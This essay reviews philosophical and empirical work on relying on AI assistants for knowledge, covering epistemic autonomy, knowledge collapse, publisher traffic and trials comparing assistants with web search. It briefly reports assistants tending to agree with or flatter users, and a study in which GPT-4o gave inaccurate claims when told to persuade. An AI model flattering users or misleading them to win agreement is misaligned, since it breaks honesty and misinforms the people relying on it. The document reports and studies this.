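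Keeping the ability to judge for oneself seems less worthwhile if the assistant is easy to replace. A user who loses one assistant can switch to another, relearn the skill, or ask a neighbour who has kept it. Few people who look things up are in the position of a sailor whose satellite navigation fails in mid-ocean, when it is too late to learn to use a sextant.

Capture is different because she gets no sign that it has happened. She won't know to switch or relearn, so only a skill she already has can help her. Here the insurance and self-undermining arguments both support keeping the skill of judging sources. The insurance argument also supports keeping the ability to find sources, since without an assistant she would have to find the regulator's page herself.

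Levy would reply that the policy has little benefit. He holds that relying on oneself works less well than relying on a reliable authority, and tends to work no better than relying on an unreliable one. In *Against Intellectual Autonomy* (2023), he considers Heather Battaly's suggestion that being an "epistemic loner" might be a virtue where deceivers far outnumber honest sources. He says the loner may avoid some falsehoods but doesn't replace them with truths, and that in any realistic case she would have to learn from other people that her surroundings were so bad.

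Levy is probably right about difficult scientific questions. But an authority can be less accurate than a coin toss. If the captured assistant is right about the manufacturer's recalls only 30 per cent of the time, the woman does better judging for herself, even though she is out of practice and right only 55 per cent of the time. Levy's stronger point is that she is unlikely to discover the capture alone. Her skill may be largely in recognising which journalist or pharmacist to believe when they report it.

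### Understanding why

Correct answers may also leave out something valuable. Hazlett's *Understanding and Testimony* discusses Pritchard's example of someone who knows that faulty wiring burned down a house but has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Alison Hills would say this person may know why the house burned down without understanding why. For her, understanding why something is true involves abilities, such as explaining it in one's own words and working out what to conclude in a similar case. Someone who lacked these abilities couldn't work out whether the same fault threatened the garage.

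Hazlett doubts that knowing why and understanding why are so different. He thinks the same person could just as naturally say that she doesn't really *know* why the house burned down, since she can't see how faulty wiring would start a fire. Whichever word we use, she is missing something useful, and an assistant that told her only "faulty wiring" didn't provide it.

An assistant might be able to pass on understanding as well as facts. Philosophers disagree about whether one person can give another understanding by telling them something, as people do with ordinary facts. Those who say no often argue that understanding is an achievement, which learners have to accomplish for themselves. Hazlett sets out two replies. The first is that some understanding takes no effort. A man who comes home to a shredded pillow and a dog chewing on a scrap of it immediately understands what happened. The second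 is that taking someone's word can itself be hard work, because the hearer has to interpret what the speaker says and assess whether to believe it.

Even if the pessimists are right, an assistant can help as a good teacher does, by explaining that a loose connection heats up and sets fire to whatever is near it, and then answering questions until the user can apply the idea to her garage. The argument from understanding is therefore a good objection to collecting bare answers but a much weaker objection to using assistants.

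Understanding also doesn't guarantee truth. Levy describes someone who studies the collapse of the World Trade Center and ends up believing a conspiracy theory about it. She no longer knows what happened, but she has gained a kind of understanding. She may be able to say what would have happened if a plane had struck at a different angle, which most people who believe the true account cannot.

### Autonomy as a virtue

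In their 2007 book *Intellectual Virtues*, Robert Roberts and Jay Wood count autonomy as a virtue, along with firmness and humility. Autonomy in their sense is compatible with relying on other people. As Levy explains their view, the autonomous person resists some outside authorities and critics, and accepts others by making them her own, which she does by understanding a tradition well enough to improvise within it. They say, for example, that Mother Teresa could not have been an autonomous Christian without understanding Christian moral tradition.

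Levy thinks hardly anyone meets this standard outside a narrow field. Many believers who know that their God is supposed to be everywhere at once still sometimes imagine that he must finish one task before starting another. And a person who fully understood a body of expertise would no longer need to defer to it, so the standard can't help the rest of us defer well. Roberts and Wood also offer an easier standard, under which a person may accept what she doesn't grasp if she understands why the source has authority. The woman could meet it by knowing that the assistant takes its answers about recalls from the regulator's notices.

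Levy finds this weaker condition plausible but prefers to call the virtue "intellectual interdependence". He argues that praising autonomy makes it harder to answer people who reject experts in its name. The user still has to do almost as much under the new label, and still needs the ability to judge sources. As Levy describes it, a person who defers well always looks for signs of competence and consensus, considers whether the speaker shares her values, and asks whether the claim is plausible.

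Zagzebski takes autonomy to be self-government by conscientious reflection. She thinks such reflection leads people to defer to others, so she holds that autonomy requires deference. Tanesini instead defines autonomy as the ability to form, revise and sustain beliefs responsibly in the light of one's own reasons. On both accounts, a user can take many facts from an assistant and remain autonomous, but she would lose her autonomy if she could no longer reconsider any of them.

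Coeckelbergh (2025) describes this danger in *AI and Epistemic Agency*. He uses "epistemic agency" to mean the control people have over forming and revising their beliefs. He adapts an example about Claire, who grew up among racists, believes that white people are superior, and is trying to stop believing it. She remains free to change her mind, but propaganda aimed at her, a feed in which nobody disagrees, and statistics that link skin colour to success without explaining the causes make the old belief easier to keep than to revise. Coeckelbergh adds that this gives some people and companies more power than others to decide what counts as true.

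His examples mostly concern social media, where material reaches Claire whether she asks for it or not. An assistant might make it easier for her to revise her beliefs, because she could ask it in private for the evidence against what her family taught her. It might also agree with her, as assistants tend to do. Which happens will depend on the assistant and on how she phrases the question.

Autonomy probably matters less for drug recalls than for Claire's beliefs about other people. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Epistemic Autonomy* project suggests that deferring to others about facts is much less troubling than deferring to them about values. Dellsén argues that thinking for oneself is valuable in people whom others might consult, because a consensus among experts is more reliable if they reached it independently. On that view, a toxicologist should form her own opinion of the tablets,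 but the woman need not.

### When laypeople do their own research

Hardwig thought that a layperson who insisted on deciding everything for herself would be irrational, and Levy gives a good deal of evidence of how this goes wrong. People who reject expert opinion are often diligent. For example, some online groups opposed to Covid-19 restrictions taught their members to analyse raw infection figures and banned links to outsiders' interpretations. Levy thinks this work leads people astray because evaluating evidence takes very specialised knowledge. A historian of Renaissance Italy, for example, may be unable to assess claims about the baroque. Even a lay researcher who reaches the truth may not know it, since she will have met many objections she can't answer.

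Levy thinks laypeople should do what he calls shallow research, which means consulting reliable sources written for non-experts to find out whom to believe. In his example, borrowed from Quassim Cassam, a reader wonders about David Irving's denial of the Holocaust. She should read a popular book by the historian Richard Evans and the Wikipedia article on Irving, rather than search the German archives herself.

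This distinction removes much of the apparent conflict. A woman who opens the regulator's page to check whether a notice is genuine is doing shallow research. If she reads toxicology papers to decide whether the regulator was right to recall the tablets, she is doing the kind Levy warns against. The self-undermining argument gives her a reason to stay good at shallow research, but not to attempt the other kind.

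Levy recommends "exploratory inquiry" for people who want to understand more. For example, a pupil whose experiment seems to refute Hooke's law about springs concludes that she has made a mistake, but she still learns some physics. Levy thinks adults should investigate vaccines in the same spirit. They should expect to meet arguments they can't answer, and shouldn't change their minds because of them.

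This is sound advice about settled science, but applying it to an assistant would be risky. Generations of physicists have tested Hooke's law, whereas nobody may have checked the answer on the woman's screen. If she assumed every discrepancy was her own mistake, she would never catch one of the assistant's. Levy allows that many varied failures to confirm an official account can eventually count against it, and with an assistant they should start to count much sooner.

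### Calculators, maps and search engines

Defenders of heavy reliance can also point out that people have given up skills before with little apparent harm. Few engineers can use a slide rule, and few people remember their friends' phone numbers. Many drivers could not find their way without satellite navigation, which Zagzebski counts as a source that can have authority for its user. At each step someone could have argued for keeping the old skill as a backup, but hardly anyone who let it go has had reason to regret it. On this view, anyone who thinks assistants are different has to explain why.

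AI assistants differ from earlier tools such as navigation systems, which mostly replaced remembering and calculating. Users still decided when to trust those tools, and they could usually see when the tools were wrong. A driver sent down a road that doesn't exist finds out when she gets there, but a woman who wrongly believes her tablets are safe may never learn of the mistake. Some people also ask assistants whether other sources are reliable, and so hand over that judgment too.

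Search engines have ranked sources for decades, which makes them a harder case for the critics. Coeckelbergh cites Michael Lynch's complaint that "Google-knowing" makes people passive, content to have information without seeing how it fits together. But that doesn't by itself show that people became worse at judging sources, and people using a search engine still chose among the results.

### If skill holds up, and if it falls

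If experiments showed that regular users stay as good as ever at judging sources and at judging when to defer, the self-undermining argument would no longer apply to them. Its logic would still hold, but habitual deference would not be eroding those abilities. The insurance argument would lose its practical force too, because users would keep the abilities as a backup without giving anything up. Those who value understanding could keep their view, since a person can be excellent at choosing sources and still not know how wiring starts a fire.

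Defenders of deference could dismiss a decline in people's ability to remember facts, and perhaps to find sources, as no more serious than the loss of slide rule skills. A decline in the ability to judge sources would be harder for them to dismiss. Zagzebski would have to accept that years of justified deference can erode the conscientious judgment that justified it. Levy could still say that institutions should monitor assistants, but he would then need institutions that test assistants on the questions people ask, and users who could still recognise such institutions.

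## The case that sensible individual reliance can damage shared knowledge

Even users who keep all their skills could collectively damage shared knowledge. The assistant can tell the woman about the recall only because an inspector visited a factory, a regulator published a notice, and perhaps a reporter found out why the factory had ignored earlier complaints. Asking the assistant helps her only while people keep doing this work, and it may support them less than reading their work did.

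### A newsletter with a thousand readers

Suppose 1,000 people read an online newsletter about medicine safety. It costs £10,000 a year to produce, and advertisers pay 10p a visit. Each reader visits 120 times a year, so the newsletter earns £12,000. An AI assistant then starts to summarise its reports. Each reader who switches to the assistant saves time worth £6 a year. The reports are worth £30 a year to each person, whether they read them directly or through the assistant.

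The first 166 people to switch do no lasting harm. When the 167th switches, income falls to £9,996 and the newsletter closes. Everyone then loses £30 a year, though nobody had gained more than £6 from switching. Each person who switched still had a good reason to do so, because one person's visits rarely decide whether a newsletter survives.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) calls this kind of problem a tragedy of the cognitive commons, after the shared pasture that herders ruin by each adding one more cow. The comparison is inexact because facts, unlike grass, aren't used up when people use them. Instead, the money and effort that go into finding new facts run short.

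The anthropologist Alan Rogers described a related problem in 1988. In his model, some individuals put effort into learning about a changing environment, and others copy them. Copiers do better than learners while copiers are few. As they multiply, they increasingly copy outdated information from one another, until they do no better than the learners and the population is no better off than if nobody copied. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reports that Collins and colleagues added an AI system that tracks the population's average, and copying still left the population no better off. Copying did benefit the population when people could learn for themselves after a copied answer failed, but this requires them to recognise the failure.

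### Fewer visits to the people who report

Google now places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, in its search results, so many people get an answer without opening a page. Media leaders surveyed by the Reuters Institute for its 2026 forecast, 280 people in 51 countries, expected visits from search engines to fall by 43 per cent over three years (University of Oxford, *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*). *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that visits from Google Search to hundreds of publishers fell by nearly that much in a single year, between July 2025 and July 2026, based on data from the analytics firm Chartbeat. The decline was twice as steep as the year before, so these publishers lost about half their visits from Google Search over two years.

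Some of the other figures in circulation make the fall look larger than it was. Chartbeat also found that Google referrals to more than 2,500 sites fell by a third in the year to November 2025, but that year began in the month of a US presidential election. In November 2025 referrals were only 21 per cent below their May 2023 level (Tobitt, 2026, *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*), so in November 2024 they had been about 18 per cent above it. Similarweb's count for top US news sites also starts in November 2024. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, report that it fell from about 68 million visits to 47.6 million in August 2026, and they link the decline to layoffs and consolidation. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the UK's competition regulator that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89 per cent, but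 that figure is the top of a range, not an average (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*).

The July figures avoid the election problem, but they don't show how many readers publishers lost overall. Southern (2026), in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*, notes that direct visits and visits from privately shared links both grew. Search engines now account for 12 per cent of page views at North American publishers, but Southern (2026), in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*, warns that a lower share doesn't by itself mean fewer page views. It is also unclear how much AI has contributed to publishers' problems. Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, argues that direct visits had been falling for some time, partly because audiences changed, and that AI is not the root cause.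 This is hard to reconcile with the growth in direct visits that Chartbeat recorded.

The effect on shared knowledge depends on which work stops when advertising revenue falls. A drug regulator isn't funded by advertising, so it would still publish recall notices. Readers would lose little if a site that rewrites press releases closed. They would lose much more if a reporter who could discover that the regulator had ignored complaints lost their job, because assistants can't summarise reporting that hasn't been done.

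### When everyone asks the same few systems

Suppose 1,000 people each decide for themselves whether a certain medicine is safe with alcohol, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of being wrong. About 200 get it wrong, but they live among 800 who could correct them. If they all ask an assistant that is wrong about 5 per cent of such questions, each person is much less likely to be wrong. But on one question in 20, all 1,000 are wrong, and none of them has any reason to correct the others.

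A similar problem arises in research, where scientists reduce error by averaging many studies. If each study's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of *n* studies has variance σ²ρ + σ²(1 − ρ)/*n*. Adding studies shrinks only the second term. If a typical study is off by 10 points, the average of 100 independent studies is typically off by 1. With a correlation of 0.25, it is typically off by about 5, and adding a million more studies would barely reduce that. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) models AI as an instrument that produces studies faster but makes their errors more alike. In that model, knowledge rises and then falls as AI's share of the work grows.

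Marchal and colleagues expect assistants to become more alike because developers train them on overlapping data for similar purposes. People can also spread an assistant's errors without knowing it. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films ever and then writes the article himself. Readers take it for an independent opinion, and an AI detector would not flag it. Writers had the same effect when they all relied on Google's top results, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce. The size of the danger depends on how often different assistants make the same mistakes, which researchers can measure.

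### What drops out of the answers

A true answer can still leave people knowing less than they might. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) imagines someone who asks what causes inflation and is told "monetary policy". The answer omits what other schools of economics think, though it isn't a fabrication. Language models tend to give common answers, and Peterson fears that people will gradually stop encountering rarer ideas.

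His simulation represents everything there is to know as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, people can pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample from the middle, or do nothing. They earn more if their sample brings public knowledge closer to the true curve, and they learn from earlier rounds which kind of sample earns more. Public knowledge is a curve fitted to the latest 100 samples. Its distance from the true curve runs from 0, a perfect match, to 1, no overlap. After nine generations the distance is 0.09 if AI samples cost as much as full ones, 0.22 if they are 20 per cent cheaper, and 0.40 if they are half price.

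The result depends heavily on how much the AI leaves out. In the default version, the AI samples only within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, which excludes roughly 40 per cent of the curve. When Peterson widened this to two standard deviations, the effect was minimal. The result also depends on turnover, because each new generation assumes that what the public knows is all there is, and the AI's limits tighten to match. Without turnover, the tails get thinner but the loss doesn't grow. The simulation shows what would happen if assistants omitted as much as it assumes, but whether they do would have to be measured. It also suggests a partial remedy, since people who quickly learned that rare knowledge was valuable went back to looking for it.

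Local knowledge may be especially at risk. In a model from *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, systems that learn from local or specialised data improve what people learn in every environment. Replacing them with one global system makes learning worse in at least one respect, perhaps about the soil in a particular valley. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adds that the knowledge people can easily reach also influences which issues they think are important, so they may not notice what has been lost.

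### Whether people would stop producing knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, ask whether people would keep producing general knowledge at all. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of one's own case, such as one's symptoms. Someone who works to understand her own case also adds a little to general knowledge, like a programmer who fixes a bug and posts the solution. But she does this work only for her own benefit, and an AI system that advises on her case gives her less reason to do it. General knowledge goes out of date, so it shrinks unless people keep adding to it.

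In this model, knowing one's own case is worthless without general knowledge. As general knowledge shrinks, the reward for effort therefore falls, and people put in less. Whether this becomes a downward spiral depends on the elasticity of effort, or how strongly people respond to a change in the reward. At an elasticity of 4, a 10 per cent cut in the reward reduces effort by about a third.

Suppose the stock of general knowledge is already small and then halves. The effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. The stock then recovers if the elasticity is below 4 and dwindles towards nothing if it is above 4. At an elasticity of 2, people cut their effort to a half, which is more than enough to maintain the stock. At 6, they cut it to an eighth, which is too little.

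Above an elasticity of 4, a society keeps its general knowledge only if it starts with plenty and the AI's accuracy stays below a certain level. Beyond that level, every society loses its general knowledge, even though the personal advice is excellent. Below an elasticity of 4, societies don't lose their general knowledge this way, but more accurate advice still leaves them with less of it. In both cases, people's long-run welfare eventually falls as the advice gets more accurate, while better ways of pooling what people learn always raise it.

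There is some evidence that people do cut back. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that found less activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, as people turned to AI for the same help. Other research found less reading and writing of Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. But as *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* points out, Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure the elasticity on which collapse depends. The same paper calls the assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge increasingly implausible. AI systems already find new mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for AI-created knowledge in an extension of their model, where general knowledge settles at a low level instead of vanishing. Still, computation alone cannot reveal that a machine in a particular factory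 has cracked, so someone has to look or install a sensor.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap. Real societies contain older people who pass on what they know, and people who investigate things because they enjoy it. If enough of them carried on when the reward was low, general knowledge would not fall to zero. The total collapse in the original paper's title is therefore its least secure claim. Its finding that people produce too little general knowledge, because most of the benefit goes to others, needs much weaker assumptions.

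### Reliable answers without reasons

Hardwig's chains of dependence have to end with somebody who has looked into the matter. A commuter who crosses a bridge, for example, depends on the engineers who designed it. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that heavy use of assistants could leave fewer people at the ends of those chains. Hila thinks a community's knowledge is justified collectively if people understand the reasons for claims in their own field and keep assessing the reliability of their sources in other fields.

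On this view, an assistant can reliably pass on conclusions that people have already justified, but it has no access to the reasons that justify them. A commuter who asks it whether a bridge is safe loses nothing, since she never knew the reasons. But if engineers also accept its answers without working through the reasons, there may be nobody left who can explain why the bridge is safe or notice when a new material makes an old rule dangerous. Assistants would then have fewer well-justified conclusions to pass on, and people would get used to lower standards.

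Hila warns of this danger but does not measure it, and concedes that if reliable knowledge stagnated, people would have new incentives to reason things out. That correction depends on someone noticing the problem. Engineers would learn quickly from a cracked bridge, but a mistaken belief about a drug's long-term effects could go uncorrected for decades.

### Paying for what assistants use

Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, propose that an assistant should be able to show what evidence it used, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and what would prove its conclusion wrong, so that experts could examine its reasons. They also propose signed digital records of who made a piece of content and with what tools, although such records could help governments or companies spy on people. They want libraries and universities to maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", which are protected collections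 that people have vetted, and they want communities to have a say in how AI systems represent their knowledge. Finally, they call for public and private investment in journalists, librarians, academics and others who produce or look after knowledge. Only this last proposal would pay for new facts. A sanctuary can, for example, preserve what was known about a drug last year but lack any record of a recall issued this week.

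Assistants may also widen what people know. Marchal and colleagues suggest that assistants could help transcribe oral traditions and bring neglected sources into common use. Someone who reads only English can ask about a warning that a regulator published only in Finnish. Peterson's simulation compares AI with research across the whole range of knowledge, but even a narrow answer may be broader than what many users would otherwise have read, which is the first search result or nothing.

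Licensing could replace some of the lost income. In the newsletter example, a licence fee of £10 a year for each of the 1,000 users would cover the newsletter's whole cost, and each user would still be £20 better off than if it closed. Abu-Fadel reports that Google is expanding licensing pilots and payment tests. But a developer, like a reader, may do best by letting others pay for the newsletter and picking up the facts once they have spread, because copyright generally protects a report's wording and not the facts in it.

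Giving up the assistant would help the newsletter very little, because the woman's visits bring in only £12 of its £12,000. She could instead keep the assistant and send the newsletter £12 a year, which would leave it as well off as if she had never switched. If she owes something to the people who gather the facts, she can pay them without changing how she looks things up. Most people may not bother to pay voluntarily, which is an argument for collecting the money through taxes or compulsory licence fees.

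### Whether a shared harm makes a belief unjustified

The harm an action causes is normally a reason not to do it, but not evidence that a belief is false. A man who flies to Madrid adds to climate change, but he is no less justified in believing that the plane will land there. Similarly, the woman may contribute to the newsletter's closure by asking her assistant about the recall, but still have excellent grounds for believing the answer.

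Some philosophers hold that a belief needs more evidence when holding it could wrong somebody, a view known as moral encroachment. This view doesn't address the harm here, which comes from asking the assistant and would be just as great if every answer were true. Even if the woman doubled her evidence about the recall, the newsletter would earn nothing more.

The harm could still affect her justification indirectly, by making the assistant less accurate. If the newsletter closes, the assistant starts repeating rumours, and she learns of this, she has a defeater, a reason to doubt its answers. A reliabilist would say her justification may weaken even before she learns. But in both cases the problem is the loss of accuracy, which would be the same if the newsletter had closed for reasons unrelated to AI.

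Hila's account of duties connects the shared harm more closely to the individual. Suppose a toxicologist at the regulator approves a recall only because an assistant recommended it. If the assistant has a good record, her belief that the tablets are dangerous may be well supported. But doctors and patients rely on her to have examined the data, and by signing the notice she leads them to think that she has. She has let them down even if her belief is true and well supported. The woman at home has given nobody that assurance, and Hila's standard requires only that she keep assessing her assistant's reliability.

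## Are assistants more accurate than what people would otherwise use?

Whether a user should rely on an assistant depends on how its error rate compares with that of the source she would otherwise use. Suppose an assistant gets 10 answers in 100 wrong. A man who would otherwise believe the first post in his feed, and be wrong 25 times, should switch to the assistant, but a pharmacist who would otherwise check the regulator's database, and be wrong twice, should not. The woman with the tablets might be in either position, depending on whether she is at her desk or on a bus. For many small questions, people would otherwise look nothing up.

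Many of the figures that make headlines come without any comparison. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters graded assistants' answers about the news and found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of them. Many of the issues concerned sourcing, while 20 per cent of the answers had major problems with accuracy. The journalists didn't grade any other source by the same standard. They would surely have found faults in a page of search results or a day's tabloids too, but the study doesn't show whether they would have found more or fewer.

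A comparison can measure the accuracy of what a source shows people or of what they believe after using it, and the results can differ. If a page of search results has nine false links and one true one, what the reader believes afterward depends on which she opens. If an assistant's answer is false but so odd that she rejects it, it doesn't mislead her. Trials that measure beliefs account for this, but they are slow and expensive, so the models in them are usually out of date by the time the results appear.

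### Trials that compare assistants with search

One large trial of this kind comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports trials with 2,858 people in the UK, including 1,147 in the main trial. Participants in the main trial rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy, researched two of the four subjects, and then rated the statements again. The researchers randomly assigned 584 people to use an assistant (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) and 563 to use a search engine. The two subjects that each person did not research served as a check, because ratings can drift when people see the same statements twice.

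Research made both groups' beliefs slightly more accurate, by an average of 0.26 on the scale of the study's statistical model. The improvement was 0.02 larger for people who used an assistant, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Assistant users took about 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for the other group.

The paper's title claims more than this. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of up to 0.05 in either direction would be too small to matter. Showing that assistants and search are equivalent by that standard would require the whole interval to lie between −0.05 and 0.05, but it extends past both limits. Luettgau and colleagues count the fact that the interval contains this range in favour of their conclusion, but it shows only that the difference may be negligible. By a rough calculation, the interval is also consistent with assistants having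 improved people's beliefs by 30 per cent less than search did, or by two-thirds more. So the trial found no sign that assistants leave people worse informed, and it makes a very large disadvantage unlikely, but it doesn't exclude a moderate one.

The other 1,711 people took part in a separate comparison between ordinary GPT-4o and versions instructed to flatter users' existing views or to persuade them. The instructions made no detectable difference to how accurate people's beliefs became.

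The assistants in the trial could not search the web. Most now can, and search engines now put AI-written summaries above their links, so both sides of the comparison have changed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* acknowledges that the trials covered one country and a handful of models in short sessions, and that behaviour changes with each new release. Accuracy also depends on the subject. People have written about immigration and climate change for decades, so a model can learn a lot about them in training, but it could not have learned about last week's drug recall that way.

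Smaller studies mostly found similar results. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, ran two nationally representative US experiments, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no help, and about as much as people who used Google. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, had 194 people research a debated topic, such as whether to ban bottled water, using either an assistant or a search engine. They expected assistant users to learn fewer new arguments and reason less well, but found no significant difference in either. A study of that size could easily miss a modest effect, and this one counted arguments without checking whether they were true.

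*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reviews several more comparisons and concludes that assistants don't significantly outperform web search but do save effort. In one, Liang and colleagues had people complete 24 tasks with both Bing Chat and Bing Search. Participants did equally well with each but felt more successful with Bing Chat. In another, Si and colleagues found that people checked claims about as accurately with an assistant as by reading Wikipedia passages, and did so faster.

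The evidence is mixed. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) cites work by Nelson and colleagues that found search engines more factually reliable than assistants. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen cite a much larger set of studies by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants, in which people who used language models gained shallower knowledge than people who searched the web, though shallow knowledge can still be accurate. In contrast, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, found a clear advantage for an AI tool they had designed for fact-checking. People who read its verdict and supporting evidence judged 84 per cent of claims correctly, compared with 73 per cent for people who checked the claims themselves and 59 per cent for people who read unrelated news.

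The 11-point gap between the first two groups is less reliable than it looks. The researchers later recruited the people who checked for themselves, instead of assigning them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Those people could also use any tool, possibly including an assistant. The comparison with unrelated news doesn't have these problems, because the researchers assigned people to those groups at random, and it shows that a good AI summary is much better than nothing.

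### False stories that governments spread

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a harder test, which the American broadcaster ran in July 2026 with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, they gave six assistants and four search engines a neutral question about whether the event had happened and a question that assumed it had, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" when Russia had shelled it.

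The assistants debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. They failed in 12 of 180 answers (7 per cent), while the search engines failed on 18 of 120 pages of results (15 per cent). The failure counts appear in Abu-Fadel (2026), *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, a trade-press article that an AI system drafted and Abu-Fadel edited.

However, "failure" meant different things for assistants and search engines. An assistant's answer failed if it neither challenged the story at the start, nor analysed it accurately anywhere, nor reached the right conclusion. A page of search results failed if every relevant link on it repeated the story uncritically. A single better link was enough for the page to pass, even if hardly anyone would open it. If only one of a page's four relevant links avoids the falsehood, the page passes, but a reader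 who opens one of them at random will land on the false story three times in four. The search engines did worse despite this lenient standard.

The standard for assistants was also lenient. They debunked three-quarters of the stories and failed on 7 per cent, but nearly a fifth of their answers were in between, which NPR calls muddled. When the testers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI replied that the claim came from the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. It didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, so a reader who stopped after two paragraphs would have been misled. Counting muddled answers as failures would raise the assistants' failure rate to about 25 per cent, above the figure for search, but a fair comparison would then need a stricter standard for search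 too.

The test was also small. Each false story accounted for 12 answers from assistants and eight pages of search results, so a single story could have caused all 12 assistant failures, and three stories could have caused all 18 search failures. One of the four search engines was Yandex, a Russian engine that few English speakers use. If half of the search failures came from Yandex, the other three engines failed on 9 of 90 pages, or 10 per cent, which is much closer to the assistants' 7 per cent.

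AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than either. They debunked most of the stories, but they failed more often than the ordinary links below them. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and were mostly wrong. Someone who searches the web therefore often reads an AI answer first, and how reliable it is depends on the search engine. Google objected that many of the failed answers gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare. The second point is fair. These results are weak evidence about everyday questions, but they are relevant when somebody sees a shocking claim and wonders whether it is true.

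Searching online to check a false news article can make people more likely to believe it. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett et al., 2024) reports this effect across five experiments in which people judged news articles, some of them false, and some participants were encouraged to search online first. The effect was concentrated among those whose searches returned low-quality sources.

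This result seems to conflict with the British trial, in which searching made beliefs more accurate, but the difference is probably due to the topics. A search about immigration turns up official statistics and long-established news sites. Few reliable sites cover an obscure false story, so a search for its headline may mostly find pages that repeat it. An assistant that searches for the same words may find the same pages, so the result alone doesn't favor assistants. NPR's test suggests that assistants often do better, but NewsGuard had already fact-checked all 15 stories in the test.

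### People who already believe something false

Assistants can also correct beliefs that people have held for years. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2 then argued against the theory with some of them, and their average confidence fell by 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9. It fell by 1.4 points among those who talked to the model about something unrelated. Of the people who initially thought their theory was probably true, 23 per cent thought it was probably false after GPT-5.2 argued against it, compared with 1.5 per cent after an unrelated conversation.

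In an earlier experiment with a GPT-4 model, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out why it worked. Neither warning people that the AI would try to change their minds nor halving the length of its replies had a detectable effect. But when the researchers told the model to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments, confidence fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard conversation. People seem to have responded mainly to the evidence, and much less to the AI's manner or reputation, which is how we would want them to decide whether to believe an assistant.

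These experiments don't show that people's own assistants will correct their false beliefs. The researchers instructed the model to counter the theory or to supply relevant facts, whereas a believer at home may ask for more evidence for it. The experiments also had no group that used a search engine. Costello and colleagues suggest that people might be similarly effective if they could supply comparable evidence. An assistant's advantage may be that it can produce a relevant fact about almost any theory within seconds, which few friends or relatives can do.

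An assistant can also correct someone's belief while telling them things that are false. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) cites experiments in which Hackenburg and colleagues told GPT-4o to persuade people by giving them information. Only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The experiments used a model from March 2025 and were not about conspiracy theories, but they show why a study of beliefs can't replace a study of accuracy. Someone may correctly stop believing that the moon landings were faked after reading four good arguments and one invented quotation, and then repeat the quotation to friends.

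### Answers about today's news

To answer a question about this morning's news, an assistant has to find a report and read it correctly. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six assistants did this over 14 days in February 2026. Each day a language model wrote 150 questions from that day's BBC reports in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each question asked for a detail, such as a date, a place or an exact figure, and had five options to choose from. The assistants gave 12,600 answers in all.

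Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6 per cent right, Grok 4 95.0, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4 and GPT-5 85.0. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, got 69.0. In 2022 the best systems got about 60 per cent on a comparable test using a weekly news quiz. Most of the improvement in 2026 depended on retrieval. Without web search, the assistants' scores on the North American questions fell to between 51 and 61 per cent. This is still well above the 20 per cent expected from random guessing, partly because today's news is often about people and disputes that were already in the news last year.

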